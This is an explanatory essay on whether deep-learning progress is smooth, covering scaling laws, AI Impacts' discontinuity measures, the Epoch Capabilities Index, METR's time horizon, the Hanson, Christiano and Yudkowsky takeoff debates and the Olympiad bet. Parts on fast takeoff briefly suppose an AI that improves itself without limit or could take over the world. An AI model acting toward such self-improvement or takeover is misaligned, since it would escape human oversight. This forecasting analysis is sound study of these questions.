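# Whether progress in deep learning is smooth, and how much individual researchers' choices move it

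## What "smooth progress" means, and the two questions in dispute

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the early layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges in a photograph, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most of the leading general-purpose systems now share one network design, the transformer, which has a mechanism for concentrating on the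 most relevant parts of its input.

Deep learning systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, but people who study them disagree about how they improve. Some think that capability, meaning what a system can do on tests or in real tasks, rises along steady trends that no single discovery changes much. Others think it depends on a few ideas that might have come years earlier or later than they did. The disagreement matters to researchers deciding whether to pursue, publish or hold back a result, because they need some view of what would happen otherwise.

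Bengio and colleagues name three inputs to progress: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods, and a better algorithm either reaches the same performance with less compute or makes new abilities possible. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, datasets 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between twofold and sixfold. The last range is wide because the evidence for it is limited. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute behind leading language models has risen roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

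A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the quantity of one or more inputs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported such laws for models that predict text. Performance there means the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. For data the law has the form

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

where D is the amount of training text and D₀ is a constant; the exponent is the one that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives for the 2020 result. Ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80. Another tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.80 again, and halving the loss takes some 1,500 times as much text. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the version for compute as a floor plus a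 power law, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute one adds.

A straight line on that graph does not imply steady progress over time, because the formula does not include time. Progress is steady over the years only if companies keep buying chips and training larger models at a regular pace. If they stopped, progress could end even though the law still held exactly. A new algorithm can also change the formula's constants. A scaling law is therefore a reason to expect smooth progress from a given method as its inputs grow, but it does not describe how the methods themselves improve.

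### Measuring a jump

Judging whether progress was smooth requires a way to measure jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the history of many technologies, defines a discontinuity as an advance well above the earlier trend, and measures its size in years of past progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at a hundred, and reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend.

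The subtraction has an odd consequence. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing ground in a day, it shows no discontinuity at all. Metrics that start from zero cause a different difficulty, since the first scooter ever built represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore sets such cases apart. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

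The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight. They were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak.

Something similar happens with language models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the metric the researcher chose. Suppose that a model doing addition gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1 to 11 per cent; as p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, it rises to 60 per cent.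 A test that marks only whole answers would therefore show a sudden jump even if the share of correct digits rose gradually. Quanta Magazine reports that the three researchers found such gradual gains when they counted correct digits.

This does not explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, also describes sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the internal representations that form during single training runs. Jumps can also come from a change in method rather than scale. Bengio and colleagues mention that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

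How smooth progress looks also depends on how often it is observed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. In Epoch AI's published table, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 126.2 on its release in March 2023 and GPT-5 scores 150.0 in August 2025. Comparing only these two models shows a single leap of 24 points, but tracking each new record from any company shows ten steps between them, none larger than 6.6 points. Large gains between versions can also fit a longer-term trend. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI used the time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and both gains fit the longer-term trend.

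The number of discontinuities also depends on which trend one extrapolates. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. For the land speed record, AI Impacts find no discontinuity of ten years against one linear trend through all the records, but four when they divide the history into several linear trends.

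The same sensitivity affects the AI index. Its largest step in that period came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The record had risen by about three points a year from GPT-4 until June 2024, and on that trend the 6.6-point step is a discontinuity of two years. Epoch AI fits a slope of six points a year to non-reasoning models over a longer period, and on that slope the discontinuity is a little under one year. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' threshold. However, that threshold comes from a study of ships, bridges and explosives, and an advance that arrives two years early matters in a field where plans run for a year or two.

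The slope changed more. Epoch AI reports 14 points a year for the reasoning models, against six for the others. But in another analysis of the index, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out. A change of slope is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, but a forecast that extended the old line would have been wrong by a growing margin.

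### Many small steps or a few large ones

Writers on the subject often call the two positions "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress, but these terms don't capture what people want to know, which is how far the past pace of progress is a guide to the future. Taken literally, all progress in AI is discontinuous, since models come out on particular days. Continuity also doesn't make a curve predictable. The early part of an S-shaped curve gives little indication of where it will level off, even though the curve has no breaks. A staircase with even steps is discontinuous but easy to extrapolate.

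Both sides accept that ideas arrive one at a time, but they disagree about how often ideas arrive and how much each one changes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects frequent, modest improvements wherever many people are working hard on a problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thinks it more likely that some progress will come from rare insights that change a great deal at once.

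If ideas arrive at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ a year, and each adds s points to some index, the average gain is λs points a year. The standard deviation of a year's gain, the typical distance from that average, is s√λ. Many small ideas and a few large ones can produce the same average gain, say 14 points a year, with very different variation. If a hundred ideas arrive in an average year, worth 0.14 points each, the standard deviation is 1.4 points and the graph looks like a line. If one idea arrives every two years on average and is worth 28 points, the standard deviation is about 20 points and some 60 per cent of years bring no progress. Over a long enough period the two graphs have the same slope, but a short stretch of either could mislead an observer about which process produced it.

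Real ideas vary in size. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, interprets the literature on innovation as showing that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while. How much the bigger ones affect measured progress depends partly on how broad the metric is. A broad index averages over many ideas, which hides most of the jumps, whereas the score on a narrow test may depend on a single trick. Averaging hides jumps poorly, though, if a handful of ideas account for most of the total value.

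### Smoothness and replaceability

Whether progress was smooth is a separate question from whether it would have been the same without a particular person. The second question is about what would have happened otherwise, so a graph of actual progress isn't enough to answer it. Progress could be smooth or uneven, and in either case it might or might not have depended on particular people.

Progress can be smooth while its leaders are replaceable. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the Epoch index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If every OpenAI model were removed from the table, the first model to reach 150 points would be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, about three and a half months after GPT-5.

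Progress can also be smooth and depend on very few people. If a laboratory works alone on a problem and makes a small improvement every month, its progress is steady but ends when the laboratory closes. The frontier of AI is somewhat like this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set all thirteen of the records that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, and OpenAI alone set ten. Without these three companies, the first model to reach 150 points would be xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026, a delay of a little over six months. This estimate is crude. It ignores that the remaining companies could learn from the leaders' products, which makes the delay look too short, and that many of the leaders' staff would have worked elsewhere, which makes it look too long.

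When progress jumps, several groups may have been close to making the same jump. Within about four months of the first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one that scored higher than both o1-mini and o1-preview, and Google had released another that roughly matched them. A sudden advance therefore doesn't necessarily give the group that made it a long lead. We can't tell from the release dates how far DeepSeek and Google had got on their own, because everyone knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked.

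The steamship *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, is the opposite case. AI Impacts estimated that it was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size. Three years earlier, the largest ship in the world had been only about 4 per cent bigger than the navy's largest. Nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for roughly four decades. Without Brunel, a ship of that size would very probably not have been built until much later.

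The *Great Eastern* example relies on the idea of counterfactual delay, which applies equally to AI. The counterfactual delay due to a person, a result or a decision is how much later something would have happened without it. In AI, the event of interest is often reaching a stated level of capability, and the expected date of that event is called a timeline. The effect of one person's choice on a timeline can shrink at several steps. If a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, the company may hire someone nearly as good, so the field loses less work than the researcher would have done. The lost work changes the timeline only if it would have contained a significant idea, if other people are slow to find that idea or to learn of it when its finders keep it secret, and if later progress depended on having it early.

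Suppose an idea is worth three months of the whole field's progress, and a rival would have found it a year after its first discoverer did. Without that discoverer, AI would be three months behind for that year and then catch up. Capabilities that the field would otherwise have reached during the year would arrive up to three months late, but those five years away would barely be delayed, unless other research had to wait for the idea.

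## The arguments for steady progress and for jumps

How much a single idea can be worth and how soon a rival would find it depend partly on how technology advances when many people want the same thing. Two long debates have shaped what people concerned with AI risk think about this. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how abruptly advanced AI would arrive. In 2018 Paul Christiano restated the case for gradual progress in an essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and in September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over it point by point in an online chat. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to abilities far beyond human ones.

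*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, recounts both debates. In 2008 Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks unlikely. Neither his argument about the size of innovations nor Christiano's version of the gradual view depends on that forecast.

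### Christiano's case

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of roughly 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano therefore expects growth to accelerate enormously even in a slow takeoff, and the dispute is over whether the four-year doubling comes first. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

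He begins by observing that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is still worth a great deal. If a company can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier an investor could have put up half as much for a weaker system that would transform the economy, and profited in the meantime. So people will build and use the weaker version first, and the stronger one will enter a world that the weaker one has already changed.

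This only works if nobody can skip the intermediate versions. Christiano gives two reasons to think that such jumps are rare. Making anything valuable usually takes a lot of work, and more people do that work where the returns are larger. He regards the first as a strong regularity in the history of technology and the second as a slightly weaker one about society. In a field full of well-funded groups, somebody has already made the easy gains, and many small ones remain. A single project may still jump when its members learn a trick that everybody else knows, but the best result in the field seldom does, because the leading groups already know the tricks.

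New methods replace old ones, but on this view people can see them coming. Suppose an established method produces 100 units of value and grows by 5 per cent a year, while a new one starts at 10 units and doubles every year. The new method overtakes the old after about three and a half years. Their combined value grows by 14 per cent in the first year, then by 20, 30 and 44 per cent over the next three. Growth speeds up a great deal, but there is no jump, and people have three years of data on the new method before it takes the lead.

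Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point AI systems will make AI research as a whole go twice as fast. If that first doubling takes a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Steady progress in his sense could leave very little time to react.

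Christiano does expect larger jumps in fields where few people work and when spending on a problem rises suddenly. He said in 2021 that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

### Yudkowsky's objection to smooth curves

Yudkowsky grants that earlier, weaker systems will exist. He expects that after any sudden advance, historians will be able to find a precursor and a quantity that rose smoothly through the event, but he says this doesn't help anyone predict the advance. Christiano's argument depends on a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology having a sizeable share of the impact, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should. Technology produces cognitive ability, which produces effects in the world, and a small change in the technology can make a large difference to those effects.

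The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. People who had plotted this steady growth would still have needed to know what an IQ of 200 makes possible. More generally, people can use a steady trend to predict a metric's next value, but to predict which abilities will come with that value, they also need to know how abilities depend on the metric, and that relationship may have thresholds.

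Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of neutrons changes by a constant factor each generation. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. An AI slightly too weak to improve itself might likewise differ very little in design from one that improves itself without limit, and might come a month or an hour before it instead of years.

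Christiano answers that human researchers are already improving AI, so AI's own contribution adds to theirs. He expects it to overtake theirs when the two are about equally fast, at which point capability would be doubling in something like a year. He sees no reason why AI should take over the work only once it can double its capability in ten seconds. Reactor physics offers him some support. When a reactor below the critical threshold has an outside source of neutrons, its activity settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. That level rises tenfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and tenfold again by 0.999, so the operators get a warning, but it is useful only if they know where the threshold is. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research, and asked what would go on the vertical axis.

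He also expects regulation to hide the intermediate stage. He thinks the slow part of supplying a vaccine is getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour instead of a day changes little. Useful systems could exist for years without affecting economic output, until one arrives that doesn't need anyone's permission. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment leave plenty of room for growth, and that it would be odd for every country to forbid it.

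This part of Yudkowsky's position makes it hard to test. Christiano remarked that anyone who thinks weak prototypes can suddenly become powerful should expect some sudden fortunes along the way, and that Yudkowsky declined to predict any. Christiano's own position is also hard to test, though less so, because his preferred evidence, a four-year doubling of the world economy, would come very late.

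### The examples

Much of the debate concerned historical cases, most often chimpanzees. Yudkowsky estimated that a chimpanzee has at least 95 per cent of the machinery of a human brain, but chimpanzees have had less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Humans and chimpanzees separated over about seven million years, which is short by evolutionary standards and equivalent to about one year when scaled to the history of AI since the 1950s.

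Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for producing technology, and so left large and easy improvements in other abilities unmade. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company whose sales leap when it finally sets up a sales department, but only because it had strangely forgotten to do so earlier. AI companies want useful systems and will not miss such gains for long. Yudkowsky accepted that deliberate design should change the curve somewhat, but he thought the case still shows something about what is possible, since a fairly small number of genetic changes opened up a huge range of new tasks at once.

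Christiano gives a good reason not to infer the speed of AI progress directly from the speed of human evolution, but his reply doesn't show that partial versions of general intelligence are useful enough for companies to build towards it step by step. At the time, Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had broad but shallow generality and lacked something deeper.

The Wright brothers are a weaker case for large jumps than they first appear, because on Christiano's reading their aeroplane was a jump in ability but not in importance. Yudkowsky pointed out that their earlier prototypes didn't fly under power at all, even at a fifth of the speed, and Christiano doesn't deny this. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues considered whether the brothers had known an important secret. Christiano thought they knew "a bit of stuff", but that the first aeroplane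 was nearly worthless as a product, which is also why so few people were competing to build one. Engineers had to improve it greatly before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry.

That answer is convincing about aeroplanes, but it depends on which field the invention is assigned to. In 1903 fewer people were working on powered flight than on flight in general, which included balloons and airships. After any surprise, one can define the field so narrowly around the successful approach that few people were working in it. To forecast AI this way, one has to decide in advance whether a neglected method is part of the crowded field of machine learning or a small field of its own. There may also be a limit to how many people can contribute to one line of work. Yudkowsky thinks core research teams often stop benefiting from additional members beyond about fifty.

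He made a similar point about companies, arguing that nobody can name an earlier firm that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These comparisons depend heavily on the measure. Where customers gather around one seller or one currency, a small lead in quality can produce an enormous lead in value, so market value is a poor measure of the size of the technical step. Christiano also raised a selection problem. He isn't surprised when a project picked for its success returns ten times what it cost, but he would be surprised if research spending in general returned far more than its cost. A fair test would have to count the start-ups that failed. Successful start-ups show that small differences can have large consequences, without showing that the underlying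 technology jumped.

The most relevant case is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the best human players of Go. Yudkowsky noted that it contained little that was new to AI as a whole, but broke the trend in Go. Christiano attributed the break to money, since individual programmers had set most of the earlier records before a large laboratory arrived. He estimated the jump at a few years of progress, but described this as closer to a prediction than to something he had checked. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, raised similar questions, and Christiano guessed that its value was fairly small. That guess now looks wrong about its scientific value, since two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the prize doesn't establish its economic value.

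If, as Christiano argues, AlphaGo's jump happened because a rich laboratory decided to spend money on a neglected game, then the jump depended on that decision, and the same few years of progress might have come later without it. Fewer such decisions remain in a field where every rich laboratory is already spending what it can.

### Hanson's argument from the size of innovations

The cases above were all chosen because they were striking. Hanson prefers to look at innovations as a whole, and he says most are small. He calls a field "lumpy" if a few big discoveries account for much of its progress. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that he saw no sign that any academic field was unusually lumpy.

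In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson proposed a measurement that could change his mind. Important papers tend to receive more citations than minor ones, so a field with lumpier progress should have its citations concentrated in fewer papers. Researchers had found that most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. If machine learning were exceptional, even only in recent years, its distribution should differ from the others. Hanson expected little difference.

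The proposal deserves credit for stating in advance what evidence would count against its author's view, but it is less clear that citations measure the right thing. The shared curve is very uneven. On the usual fit, the most-cited tenth of papers receive about 44 per cent of all citations. If most fields have this curve, then either they are all equally lumpy or the curve reflects how academics cite, for instance their habit of citing whatever others have cited. In the second case, a field could depend on a handful of ideas and still have the same citation curve as other fields. Companies also keep some of their most valuable methods secret, and nobody can cite an unpublished method.

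Hanson (2023) later broadened the argument in *What are reasonable AI fears*, observing that three things are rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A sudden takeover by one AI project would seem to need all three. Multiplying their probabilities gives a very small number, but this is valid only if the three are independent. A reader objected that lumpiness and breadth probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would be both sudden and broad in its effects.

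Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a more basic objection to the use of base rates. In the exchange that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, he argued that whether there is a reachable algorithm that is very different from current ones and can do science at a human level with modest compute is a fact about the world, which the modest impact of most past inventions can't change. He compared using base rates to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

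Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, defended using the history of other technologies to estimate how likely AI is to have a sudden large impact. He argued that if such impacts are rare across many unrelated technologies, there is probably some common reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and one should expect that reason to apply to AI until something suggests otherwise. If one technology in twenty had produced such a jump, for example, 5 per cent would be a sensible starting estimate for the next, to be adjusted in light of specific knowledge. Nuclear weapons used physics that no earlier explosive had used, so anyone who knew this had grounds to go far above 5 per cent. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, because he saw no reason to consider the brain a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

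### A new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that the AI that eventually surpasses humans will probably not be a language model. He expects it to come from a different approach, closer to the learning algorithms of the human brain, which researchers have yet to work out. Even if language models improve steadily in the meantime, a jump could still follow, because their trend is for a different technology.

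Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People who evolved as hunter-gatherers went on to do particle physics and build semiconductor factories with the same brains. He infers that a fairly simple method of learning and reasoning covers all these subjects, and that somebody could discover it. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from chimpanzees.

Byrnes also answers Christiano's point that people would see the newcomer years ahead. He argues that language models were useful early because they learn by imitating human writing, which gives even a mediocre model a good deal of human competence. A system that has to work things out for itself doesn't get that competence by imitation, so it does little that anyone would pay for until its learning algorithm is nearly right. It therefore wouldn't spend long as a weak but growing product. In the earlier example of the two methods, the new one would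 stay near zero throughout its early development. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence.

The argument answers Shah's question by identifying a way future AI might differ in kind from today's. Its weak point is the number of person-years, which is a judgement, not a measurement. Brains prove that such an algorithm exists, but they don't show that the first working version will be close to the best one, or that it will train quickly. New approaches in machine learning have usually needed a lot of tuning, and much of the improvement in language models came from tuning. Several wealthy companies are also looking for whatever comes after language models, and would copy a promising result as soon as they heard about it.

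The size of the jump would also depend on timing. A new method could far outperform language models if it arrives while they are mediocre, but it would exceed them by less if they are already doing most research tasks. Steady progress now would therefore make a later jump smaller without preventing it. Rivals might be close behind, as they were with reasoning models. But one small team could do thirty person-years of work, and a small team can keep a secret more easily than an industry can.

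### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an event that would come early enough to test their views. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as a $10 trillion training run, but Christiano didn't expect that one before the main dangers of AI had arrived. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. In February 2022 Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal, within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Both men thought this unlikely, but Christiano gave it less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Christiano separately gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

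Systems from two companies reached the gold threshold in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. The model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had earned 28 points and a silver medal, but they took two to three days and needed human experts to translate the problems. OpenAI's model also solved five. According to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), both companies used general-purpose reasoning models. This matters because one worry about the bet had been that a specialised program might win in a year when the problems happened to be mechanical.

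Christiano's definition required the AI to exist before the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page for a prediction market on the question, records Christiano's view that this difference was the largest source of confusion. The market resolved to yes, with his agreement. His other forecast did better, because both systems failed on problem 6, the hardest, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

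If Christiano's forecast is taken as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 16, a yes was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so the result doubles the odds in his favour, which is one bit of evidence. A no would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who began at even odds between the two forecasters should end at two to one. Reaching a hundred to one from even odds would take about seven independent results of the same strength. Even two to one may be too much, because neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours. Some readers of the post considered the doubling far too strong for that reason.

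Christiano had also written that, if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent. But he listed several limits on what the bet could test. Machine theorem-proving had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a surprise there would fall under the exception he makes for uncrowded fields. Yudkowsky's higher number also came from a general expectation that the future is hard to predict, and he had offered no particular mechanism by which AI would learn mathematics. Someone who believed in steady progress but expected a steeper trend could have given 16 per cent or more.

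The later results are consistent with either view. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score, and that an investor who gave the problems to four other leading models got 42 points, full marks, from all of them. The highest known scores from 2024 to 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, a gain of one problem each year. That looks steady, but scores cannot go above 42, and they don't reflect the drop in computation time from days to hours. Someone who in 2022 thought a gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely would still have been surprised.

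The contest gives clearer evidence about replaceability. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems and received the same score. If either company had not taken part, the first gold-level score would still have come within a few days of when it did.

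## What the measurements of capability show

The Olympiad bet depended on a single contest, but estimating how often technologies jump requires many cases. AI Impacts gathered them in a historical study of 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the warmest temperature at which any material superconducts. To find jumps, the researchers listed inventions that seemed sudden, searched online for more, offered a bounty for suggestions, and kept those for which they could find data. Because they selected for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

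Twenty of the 38 trends contained a discontinuity of at least ten years, and fifteen contained one of at least a hundred. But in many of these trends, earlier progress was so irregular that the researchers couldn't confidently say where the next point should have been. Only ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), none of them from computing, produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the ship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

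The base rate depends heavily on the denominator. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a large and robust discontinuity at some point. The average trend had one per thousand years, which suggests about a 1 per cent chance in any decade. But 1.4 per cent of new data points were such discontinuities, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has had about seven new records a year since late 2024. At 1.4 per cent each, the index would have a 10 per cent chance every year of jumping by a century's progress, which is hard to believe. The rate per data point probably overstates the chance because historical records were often years or decades apart, which gave each one more time to depart from the old trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate sample, in which 12 of 50 technologies had big jumps. Its guess that a third of those would prove large and robust gives a rate of 8 per cent,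 which it says is probably still too high.

AI Impacts also found discontinuities more often in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day. Thirteen of the 16 product features had a discontinuity of ten years or more, against two of the six performance measures, and none of those six had a large one. The samples are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that engineers can push one feature very far if they give up others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but the shells carried little explosive and were too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. In AI, a score on one narrow test is more like a product feature, while a broad index is more like a performance measure.

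The transatlantic flight of 1919 is more instructive for AI, because steady progress caused the jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes kept getting faster before they had the range to cross, and by the time they could, they were about four times as fast as liners. This was a discontinuity of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Grace makes a similar point about missiles and adds that somebody following the trends could plausibly have forecast the jump. Yudkowsky is right that smooth inputs can produce sudden effects, but people can sometimes predict those effects if they know where the threshold is. People knew how wide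 the Atlantic was, but for most economically important tasks, nobody has a comparable figure for how capable an AI must be.

AI Impacts also examined chess programs and image recognition. It found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, and it puts a jump in 2007 at a little over five years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, produced no ten-year jump in the error rate, or in the rate's logarithm or inverse. However, AI Impacts had only two years of competition data from which to set the trend, which is a weak basis for judging whether AlexNet's result came a decade early. The error rate also doesn't measure AlexNet's main effect, which was to persuade much of the field to take up deep learning.

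### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that most tests of language models tend to saturate within one to three years, at which point the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer shows which is better. Its index combines many tests (41 in Epoch AI's overview) so that it can compare models with no tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the approach to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took exams of different difficulty.

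The formula for a model's expected score on a test, as Epoch AI gives it, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how sharply scores respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the published results, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The dates of the models don't enter the calculation, so nothing in it forces progress to look steady over time.

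The points have meaning only in relation to the tests. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model that gains 14 points improves from 50 per cent to about 95. On WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same gain takes it from 50 per cent to about 75. Whether the trend is straight also depends partly on the choice of formula. Stretching the upper end of the scale would keep every model in the same order but could turn a straight line into a curve.

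On Epoch AI's scale, the thirteen records set by reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 lie close to a straight line rising 14 points a year. But many of the steps between records are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which set the last of these records, 162.5 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, has 161.7 points and an interval of nearly the same width. The gap of 0.8 points equals about three weeks of progress at the trend rate, while each interval covers more than five months. The data can rule out large jumps in this period, but they can't show whether progress was even from month to month.

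### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a more natural unit than the index's. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time people took. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

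The horizon doubled 5.2 times in the roughly 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 4.6 times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both rates are about one doubling every six months, although Epoch AI also found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. These findings are compatible if the horizon doubled about every seven months before that date and every five months after it. Comparing models more than two years apart can make growth look steady despite a change of that size.

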